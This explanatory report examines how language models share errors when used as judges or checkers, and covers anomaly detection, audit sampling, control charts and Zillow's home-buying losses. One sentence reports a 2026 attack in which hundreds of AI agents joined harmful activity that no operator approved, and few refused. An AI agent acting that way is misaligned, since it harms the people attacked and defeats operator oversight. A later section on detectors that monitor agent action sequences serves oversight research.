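In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

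The panel of nine models got 72.0% of the answers right, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent, so a firm would be seriously mistaken to treat unanimous approval as near certainty.

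People did better by this measure. Across three tests of this kind, Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, and the nine models 2.2 to 2.5. Both groups judged the same items, so the comparison is fairly direct, but it may favour people because their own majority decided which answers were correct.

The gap between models and people seems even larger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models, all now old, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the figure for people at 0.1 to 0.3.

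Those two figures may not be comparable. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Two forecasters who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. To show how much of the 0.77 comes from the models, someone would have to calculate the same correlation for individual people on the same 568 questions.

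### A vote on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Each question had only three wrong options, so some of this agreement would happen by chance. The models had no access to legal sources.

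| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 75% |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 84.3% |
| Best single model | 90.5% |
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |

The majority vote did worse than four of the models and better than the other 11. Voting therefore gave some protection against picking a weak model, but the best model alone would have been more accurate. A firm does not always know in advance which model is best for its work, but it can find out by testing the models on questions whose answers it already has.

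The 98.4% figure is harder to use. It means that for all but five questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have known which model was right without checking the law.

### Are the errors scattered at random?

Schneier and Sanders claimed that language models' errors come at seemingly random times and spread evenly over topics. If each model's errors in the Colombian results had fallen on questions at random, all 15 models would have been right on only about three of the 305 questions. They were all right on 95, so the errors were concentrated on the rest. Kohli found a similar pattern in nine judges, which were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

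The topic also mattered, but less. The Colombian models' average accuracy ranged from 81% in labour law to 71% in procedural and administrative law.

Some shared errors may come from faulty tests. Of the five questions that every model got wrong, one depended on a document the models had not received, and the researchers called another ambiguous. But in two cases the correct answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above", and the models chose a more specific answer. This shared habit could affect real work, since a model asked which of three accounts an invoice belongs to might choose one even if none is right.

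Schneier and Sanders may still be right about how these errors look to a human reviewer, who has no reason to expect trouble when the right answer is "none of the above". But an error that surprises everyone in an accounts department can still be one that most other models would repeat, and a second check is less useful when the checker is likely to make the same error.

### Asking the same model again

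Repeating a question removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model decides whether to approve each of 100 invoices. It always gets four wrong because it has learned a wrong rule. On each of another 30, it is wrong 20% of the time, and it always gets the remaining 66 right. A single attempt produces ten errors on average.

| Attempts per invoice | Errors from the wrong rule | Varying errors after a majority vote | Total |
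|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.1 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.6 | 4.6 |

However many times the firm asks, it will never get below four.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, makes the same point with the formula for effective votes. If one model's attempts have a correlation of 0.3, eight of them count as only 2.6 independent votes. The formula has a ceiling of 1 ÷ *ρ*, so at this correlation even a million attempts would count as no more than 3.3. The researchers tried giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or starting with small cases, but this did not lower the correlation.

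Changing the instructions worked no better for Kohli. Rewording them, reversing the order of the options and making the models' answers more variable all left the panel at about 2.2 votes. Asking the models to reason in writing first reduced it to 1.9. These experiments weaken the case for Schneier and Sanders's proposal to ask the same question in many different ways. Rewording did correct some answers in tests of small models by Kim, Gal and colleagues, but it is a poor way to find errors that a model makes consistently.

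Copies of one model may be no better at restraining each other than at correcting each other's errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites a 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face in which hundreds of agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused.

### Choosing a different model

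The obvious remedy is to buy the second model from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by having 15 open models from five families judge whether statements were true. They measured how often two models accepted the same false statement. They read each model's judgement with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false statements that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because, under the general formula, correlation accounted for only about half of these joint errors. The rest came from the models' individual error rates, which a change of family does not necessarily lower.

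The probes also produced fewer joint errors than the models' own yes-or-no answers (9% compared with 13%). They did so because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. So for these models, using a more accurate checker reduced joint errors more than using a checker from another company.

Tieman and Markou had modest success with a different way of choosing. They took 38 models' answers to open-ended questions and measured how well two models' texts compressed together. Texts that share more patterns compress better, so this roughly measures how similarly the models write, regardless of what they say. Pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Majority votes among five models chosen to differ as much as possible gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes among equally capable groups. This is a useful gain for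 little effort, though most of the wrong answers remain.

A second checker that misses 95% of errors hardly helps, even if its failures are completely independent of the first checker's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed that many in a 2024 test reported in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers planted 39 errors in data that a person had taken from ten documents, and the model found two. Newer models would probably do better.

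### Finding shared errors without the right answer

A firm that uses two models usually has no answer key that would show when both are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues detected some of these cases by asking each model about a statement and, in a separate question, its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error.

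Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory statements, one true and one false, and both accept the false statement in ten pairs. If they also both accept the true statement in six of those ten, the check will expose six shared errors. It will miss the other four if both models reject the true statement. In accounting, a model might be asked whether an invoice is a cost of sales and then whether it is not. A model that has learned the wrong rule will answer both questions consistently and pass.

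The researchers also trained a detector to rank statements that both models had accepted by how likely they were to be false. Of the 10% it ranked highest, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the subject, compared with the 5% to 18% expected in a random sample. The detector was much less reliable on subjects it had not trained on. It worked just as well with internal activity from one model as from both. A probe trained only to recognise true statements did better still, so the most useful addition was again a better way to tell true statements from false ones.

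### Comparing four second checks

A second check can reveal an error only if it differs from the first in some way. The table compares four common second checks, assuming a model produced the original answer.

| Error | Same model asked again | Different model | Person | Calculation or external record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off misreading of an amount | Usually reveals it | Usually reveals it | Reveals it if she reads the invoice | Reveals it if the record includes the amount |
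| Wrong rule that only one model has learned | Misses it | Usually reveals it | Reveals it if she knows the rule | Reveals it if someone has programmed the correct rule |
| Misconception that many models share | Misses it | Usually misses it | Reveals it if she does not share it | Reveals it if someone has programmed the correct rule |
| False or outdated source document | Misses it | Misses it if it uses the same document | Misses it unless she looks elsewhere | Reveals it if the record is current and separate |
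| Poor judgement based on correct facts | Sometimes reveals it | Sometimes reveals it | Often reveals it if she is an expert | Misses it |

A different model is most useful as a checker for errors that are specific to the first model. In the radiology experiment, a model checker reduced severe errors, but a more capable one did not reduce them further.

People seem to share fewer errors with models than models share with each other, but the advantage may be small. The study mentioned earlier found correlations of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and models. If every checker missed 5% of errors, those correlations would roughly mean that two models both miss about 1 error in 32, while a model and a person both miss about 1 in 45.

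Models may share people's errors partly because they learn from what people write. Spiro found that models and human forecasters tended to be wrong in similar ways on the same subjects, even for questions settled before ChatGPT existed. The finding rests on only five subjects, and the similarity disappeared in a small sample of later questions. A person's errors will probably correlate more with a model's if she sees the model's answer first, as with a nurse who hears her colleague's result before checking a dose.

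A calculation is the most reliably independent check, because its errors are unrelated to whatever led a model to accept a wrong answer. It will add ten amounts correctly even if every model gets that invoice wrong. It can still be wrong if its input is wrong, as with the Airbus, where the same sideways airflow could distort the readings of both sensors on the right side. A calculation is also narrow. It can show that a payment differs from the purchase order, but not that the firm should never have placed the order.

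These differences are a reason to combine checks of different kinds. For a large payment, software could compare the payee and amount with the order, and a person could then decide whether the purchase makes sense. Adding a second and third model would take less of the person's time, but the models' approval should not replace either check.

### Similar models at many firms

Shared errors can cause harm even when no model is supposed to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were probably unsuitable, so not every rejection was an error. But an applicant underrated by one model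 can't rely on another employer's model to rate them correctly.

In financial markets, the decisions also affect each other through prices. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three gave a buy or sell recommendation on the same stock, they all said "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen over the previous month or so. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

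The models had not communicated with each other. However, Zhang left out cases where a model advised holding the stock, which may hide some disagreement. DeepSeek was also less consistently optimistic than the other two, and 27.5% of all its recommendations were to sell. The results come from one person's records in one market and do not show that firms trade on such advice.

Limits at individual firms might not be enough if many firms' models reacted to the same signal. Suppose 50 firms each let a model sell up to €4 million of one share in an hour, and investors normally trade €100 million of that share per hour. One firm selling up to its limit would add up to 4% of normal trading and might barely affect the price. If all 50 models sold at once, they could sell €200 million, twice the normal amount, without any firm breaking its limit. Price collars might not stop them either. A collar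 that compares each order with the latest price will accept an order close to that price, even if earlier orders have already pushed the price down.

No firm can see its competitors' orders in advance, but an exchange can watch prices and halt trading across the market when they fall too far. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. Trading was halted this way four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Other rules pause trading in individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly.

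A halt can contain the damage even if nobody knows which firms are involved. It also gives people time to check what their models are doing, switch some off, and find buyers who think the price has fallen too far. Citigroup's trader took eleven minutes just to notice a mistake.

However, a halt will stop trading even after terrible news that may justify a 7% fall. It may also only delay mistaken selling. If 50 models are selling because they all misread the same announcement, they will resume selling 15 minutes later unless someone has corrected them.

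Errors that move prices slowly may never trigger a halt. Zhang reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 19.7% between 7 October and 20 November 2026, an average of about 0.7% a day, which is far below any daily threshold for a halt. Nothing suggests that language models caused this fall, but if shared errors pushed prices up or down at that pace, market-wide halts would not contain them.

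Outside markets, often no single figure like a share price shows the combined effect of shared errors. If 200 hospitals used similar models and each gave one patient a month the wrong dose for the same reason, each hospital would see only an isolated error. Someone would have to collect reports from many hospitals to discover the common cause.

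## Anomaly detection and audits of samples

A reviewer or second model usually judges one action at a time. A firm can also use anomaly detection, which compares each action with thousands of earlier ones and catches many slips. Checking a sample and looking at the errors as a group is better at exposing small errors that a model repeats.

### How a detector scores a record

An anomaly detector learns from past records what is usual. Suppose a firm pays its cleaners about £400 in the first week of every month. One common type of detector scores a new payment by its distance from the most similar past payments. A payment of £410 on the 6th is close to many earlier ones and scores low. A payment of £4,000 scores high, and so does £400 on the 23rd if the detector takes dates into account. Other detectors score how rare each value is, or compress a record into a few numbers, reconstruct it from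 them, and measure how much the result differs from the original.

The firm then investigates every record that scores above a threshold, or works down from the highest score until it runs out of time. The firm doesn't have to set a separate limit for each payee, and the detector can flag an unusual combination of ordinary values.

However, the score measures how unusual a payment is, not whether it is correct. The firm's first van purchase scores high even though the payment is correct, while a £400 bill from the cleaners for a month when they never came scores low.

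### 100,000 records

Suppose a firm has 100,000 records, including 200 slips and 300 plausible errors. Its detector flags 90% of the slips and 1% of everything else.

| Type of record | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Plausible errors | 300 | 1% | 3 |
| Correct records | 99,500 | 1% | 995 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 1,178 |

Staff would find 180 of the 200 slips by checking 1.2% of the records, which is worthwhile even though most flags are false alarms. But the detector cannot distinguish the plausible errors from correct records, so it flags both at the same rate. Someone who checked 1,178 records at random would expect to find three or four of these plausible errors.

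A lower threshold would not help much. If the detector flagged 10% of everything except slips, it would catch 30 plausible errors but also flag 9,950 correct records. A detector with more information, such as the text of each invoice, might do better, because some errors that look normal in one respect look odd in another.

### Detectors tested on company ledgers

Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, measured what an auditor would find at the top of a detector's list. They took four real company ledgers, the largest with about 280,000 entries, and altered 1.5% of the entries in five ways, which included producing extreme amounts and using an account that appeared nowhere else. Nine detectors then ranked the entries without labels marking the altered ones.

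On the largest ledger, the first 100 entries from each of three detectors included, on average, 98 altered entries. At least 95.8 of those 98 were of one kind, entries in a previously unused account, which a permitted-values rule could have caught without machine learning. An auditor who read only the first 100 entries would have learned almost nothing about the other four kinds.

What a detector finds also depends on how its designers represent the data. The three high scorers, which measure how badly they reconstruct an entry, received each account on one side of the entry as a separate variable, so a new account there stood out. Most of the other detectors received the same data but found few of the entries altered this way. The three high scorers received the account on the other side mainly as a count of how often it appeared. When that account was new, no detector placed more than 15%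 of the altered entries in its first 100 on any ledger.

The researchers also used a public ledger of a fictional company that sells gardening tools, in which 850 of the 102,429 entries were irregular. For five of the nine detectors, 96 to 99 of the first 100 entries were legitimate and involved rarely used accounts. Three detectors found every payment through a rarely used second bank account within their first 1,000 entries. None found more than 5% of the weekend entries, the entries made 10 to 29 days late, or the payments matched to an unrelated transaction.

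The mismatched payments most resemble plausible errors, because each entry looks normal by itself. Even a model trained on correctly labelled examples ranked none of the 20 in its top 1,000 entries. In a later experiment, Gronewald and colleagues counted the differences between each entry and the earlier one it referred to. This comparison, a simple form of reconciliation, put all 20 in the top 1,000.

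Simulated feedback from auditors helped a detector find more irregular entries, but mainly of kinds it was already finding. When the detector learned from reviews after every 25 entries, the number of irregular entries in 100 reviews rose from 40 to 68, while the number of different kinds rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of eight.

These tests probably overstate how well detectors would catch plausible errors, because most of the irregularities were unusual by design. None came from a machine learning model doing the bookkeeping. Language models may be better detectors. *AuditCopilot* reports that models such as Llama and Gemma outperformed both rule-based tests and older machine learning methods on synthetic and real ledgers.

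### Unusual actions by agents

A detector can examine the whole sequence of actions an agent takes. *TrajAD* (2026) covers errors such as invalid inputs to a tool, endless loops and redundant steps that seem reasonable one at a time. The researchers altered correct sequences to create faulty ones. General-purpose models struggled to tell the two apart, while a model trained for the task did better. Unlike an auditor who reads the log afterward, the trained model can stop an agent before its next step.

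Speed matters for this use. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small detector that takes 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 for a language model used as a judge. On artificial tests, the detector had an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.94, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of flags that are right. Older detectors were also fast but missed differences in meaning.

A detector's high F1 score on a test may not hold in real work, where faulty sequences are usually rarer. A detector that catches 90% of faulty sequences and flags 10% of correct ones has an F1 score of 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of each. If only one sequence in 1,000 is faulty, fewer than 1% of the sequences it flags will be faulty.

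### Unfamiliar inputs

A related check, called out-of-distribution detection, tests whether a model's inputs resemble the data it was trained on. The input monitors proposed for aircraft are an example. If a model has learned to read invoices in English and German, the check should flag one in Polish so that a person can deal with it.

Many anomaly detection methods rely on a model's uncertainty about its answer, or on how far its internal representation of an input is from those of its training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measure shows whether an input is of a new kind. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based method could recognise dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had never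 needed to distinguish cats from dogs, so its representations of the two overlapped.

A classifier's uncertainty can be a misleading sign of whether an image is unfamiliar. The classifier may be unsure about a blurred picture of a cat even though cats are familiar, and it may confidently label an unfamiliar animal, such as a dog, as a cat. The researchers accept that these methods sometimes do reasonably well on standard tests, but found that larger models and more training data did not solve the underlying problem.

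Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss errors on familiar ones. If the training data recorded hosting bills as office software, the model will repeat that error on ordinary hosting bills. A familiar input may also lack a fact the model needs, as when a routine prescription renewal omits a decline in the patient's kidney function.

### When past output defines what is normal

A detector trained on a model's own past entries learns to treat the model's repeated errors as normal. If the model has always recorded hosting bills as office software, the detector will accept the next bill recorded that way and flag one that a new accountant records correctly.

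An exact repeat can even get the lowest possible anomaly score. One detector that Gronewald and colleagues tested scored each entry by its distance to the fifth most similar entry. If six entries are identical, that distance is zero for each. Each of the four company ledgers contained between 40 and 912 entries in groups of at least six identical entries. Many were probably legitimate, but an error that a model had repeated identically in six entries would get the same score.

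A firm can avoid some of this by training the detector on records that people have checked, or on records from before it started using the model. Checking takes time, and old records become less useful as suppliers and prices change. The old records may also contain the same error if the model learned it from them.

### How an average exposes a small bias

When a model repeats the same error across many cases, an anomaly detector is less likely to flag it, but averaging the cases makes it easier to find. Suppose a model values used cars 2% too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10%. An auditor who checks one car and finds it overvalued by 2%, or even 12%, learns very little about the bias. A check that flags errors above 30% in either direction would flag about 0.27% of valuations from an unbiased model and 0.32% from this one.

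If the auditor checks *n* cars and averages the errors, the random part tends to cancel while the bias remains. The standard error, which is the typical random error in that average, is:

10% ÷ √*n*

| Cars audited | Standard error | Bias of 2%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 25 | 2% | 1 |
| 100 | 1% | 2 |
| 225 | 0.67% | 3 |
| 625 | 0.4% | 5 |

An average more than three standard errors from zero is strong evidence of bias, because an unbiased model would produce one only about once in 370 audits. With 225 cars, the 2% bias equals three standard errors. But chance can push the measured average above or below 2%, so an audit of 225 cars would find an average that far from zero only about half the time. An audit of 625 cars would do so about 98% of the time. Halving the bias would quadruple the number of cars needed.

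Sampling also works when each record is simply right or wrong. A random sample of 1,000 from the 100,000 records would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 300 plausible errors, and would include three on average. Correcting those three achieves little unless they lead the auditor to the others. If all 300 come from one misread supplier name, the auditor can search for that supplier and correct the rest, but if each has a different cause, the audit will miss almost all of them.

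### Control charts

A control chart turns an occasional audit into a continuous one. In the basic version, which factories have used since the 1920s, staff check a sample at regular intervals, plot the average and investigate if it falls outside set limits. If the car dealer audits 25 valuations a week, the standard error is 2% and the usual limits are 6% above and below zero. The 2% bias would take about 44 weeks, on average, to push a weekly result above the upper limit, because staff judge each week separately.

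A cumulative sum chart carries small deviations forward. Each week, staff add the average error to a running total and subtract an allowance, and if the total falls below zero they reset it to zero:

new total = max(0, old total + average error − allowance)

The allowance is usually half the bias the firm wants to detect, or 1 percentage point here. It stops ordinary variation from building up. The table shows a possible run of ten weeks in which the error averages 2% and the alarm is set at a total of 10.

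| Week | Average error (%) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | −1 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 (alarm) |

No single week reached the 6% limit. With these settings, the chart would detect a 2% bias in about ten weeks on average, and would raise a false alarm about once in 18 years if the model were unbiased. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. The dealer would need a second running total to detect valuations that are too low.

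### What an audit needs

The auditor needs to check the model's valuations against something that does not depend on the model, such as the price a car eventually sells for. A second model's valuation may contain the same bias, and an expert who has seen the first model's figure may move her own towards it.

The actual result also has to be known soon enough to be useful. If cars sell within two weeks, the chart runs two weeks behind. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan, and by then the same model may have approved thousands more.

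The sample should be random. If the firm with 100,000 records audited only the 1,178 that its detector flagged, it would measure an error rate of 15.5%, when the true rate is 0.5%. It would also conclude that nearly all its errors were slips, although plausible errors are more common.

Even a good random sample can hide errors that cancel each other out. A model that values cars 4% too high in one city and 4% too low in another may have an average error of zero. Separate charts for each city would reveal this, but each would need its own sample, and every extra chart adds false alarms.

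### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, an American property website, ran a service called Zillow Offers that bought homes, repaired them and resold them. Zillow made thousands of similar pricing decisions and eventually learned what each home sold for, which should have suited an audit well. Yet in November 2021 it announced that it would close the service (Zillow, 2021). It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive.

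On Zillow's November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Zillow monitored its average return per home and aimed to keep it within two percentage points of breaking even. At the end of each quarter, it also compared the cost of its unsold homes with their estimated selling prices minus selling costs. Michigan Public (2021) reported how many homes Zillow bought and sold in the third quarter.

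| Period in 2021 | What the figures showed |
|---|---|
| April to June | Average return of +5.76% per home |
| July to September | 9,680 homes bought and 3,032 sold |
| End of September | Write-down of $304 million on unsold homes |
| October to December (forecast) | Average return of −5% to −7% per home |

The return for April to June was already nearly three times the upper limit. Zillow's chief operating officer told investors that September that "a good chunk" of it came from rising home prices, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2022). The result was profitable, but it was also a sign that the forecasts had been too low. Chief financial officer Allen Parker later confirmed on the earnings call that the forecasts had not kept up with the market in the first half of the year. Zillow had meanwhile decided to buy homes faster. In the second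 half, prices rose much more slowly, and its offers proved too high.

A control chart with upper and lower limits would have given Zillow a reason to investigate its forecasts that summer. But it would have shown that the forecasts were too low, so Zillow might have responded by raising its offers further.

The main obstacle was the delay, not a shortage of cases. In the third quarter, Zillow bought about 3,200 homes a month, so it could buy nearly 10,000 in the three months before the first of them sold. Once sales began, few would be needed to detect a problem. If the errors on individual homes had a standard deviation of 10%, an average overpayment of 6% would equal three standard errors after 25 sales.

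The errors were also correlated, because a slowdown in the market lowers the selling price of many homes at once. Averaging over more homes does not remove that shared effect. The average would still show that Zillow was overpaying, but not whether the cause was a flaw in its forecasts or an unforeseeable change in the market.

Asking prices gave an earlier but less reliable sign of overpaying than sales did. Before Zillow announced the closure, KeyBanc analysts reported that, for 66% of its homes on the market, the company was asking less than it had paid. In *Zillow’s house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, Kahn (2021) described a similar Bank of America review of more than 300 homes. An overall average could have understated the problem in the worst-affected cities.

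Zillow's published accuracy figures could not show whether its valuations tended to be too high or too low. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gives the median error of its public home valuations as 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for others. A model that overvalues every home by 5% has the same median error as one that overvalues half of them by 5% and undervalues the rest by 5%. The figures also cover only estimates of a home's current value, not forecasts of its price several months later.

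Sellers' choices can bias a company's purchases even if its offers are unbiased. About 10% of serious sellers accepted Zillow's offer. Suppose half of all offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that 16% of sellers accept the high ones but only 4% accept the low ones. The overall acceptance rate is 10%, but the company overpays by an average of 3% on the homes it buys. An audit of all offers would find no bias, so the company would need to audit its purchases separately.

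The valuation that exposed the loss was also a forecast. Zillow (2022) told shareholders the following February that it was selling the remaining homes faster, and with better returns, than it had projected. Write-downs for 2021 were $407.9 million, while its November figures had implied losses of $544 million to $569 million.

### The dispute over the cause

Barton blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. He said the pandemic and the housing market that followed had produced swings far larger than Zillow had thought possible, and it would be naive to assume they would not happen again.

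Investors who sued Zillow blame a decision by its managers. Their complaint, as summarised by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, relies partly on former employees and alleges that Zillow had fallen behind its purchasing targets and started "Project Ketchup" to catch up. From about June to August 2021, Zillow allegedly raised its offers by an average of 4% to 8%, going above the prices its algorithm and pricing analysts had indicated. The court had to accept these allegations as true when it considered Zillow's request to dismiss the case, so its order does not establish that they are.

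Zillow argued that these increases were not really different from other adjustments to its pricing models. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), a request for the Supreme Court to review the case, Zillow says that it made adjustments while prices were rising rapidly, to avoid offering sellers too little, and that these "began to overshoot the mark" when the rise slowed. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a judge has scheduled the trial for September 2027.

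Both accounts include an upward adjustment that became too large. The alleged increase of 4% to 8% is close to the 5% to 7% loss per home that Zillow forecast for the end of 2021, which fits the investors' explanation. It also fits Zillow's, because the increase might have been about right if prices had kept rising as fast as before. If people did add it, the largest systematic error in this case came from a human decision that Zillow applied to thousands of homes. A check on single purchases would probably have missed the error whoever was responsible, since $424,000 is not an unusual price for a home worth $400,000.
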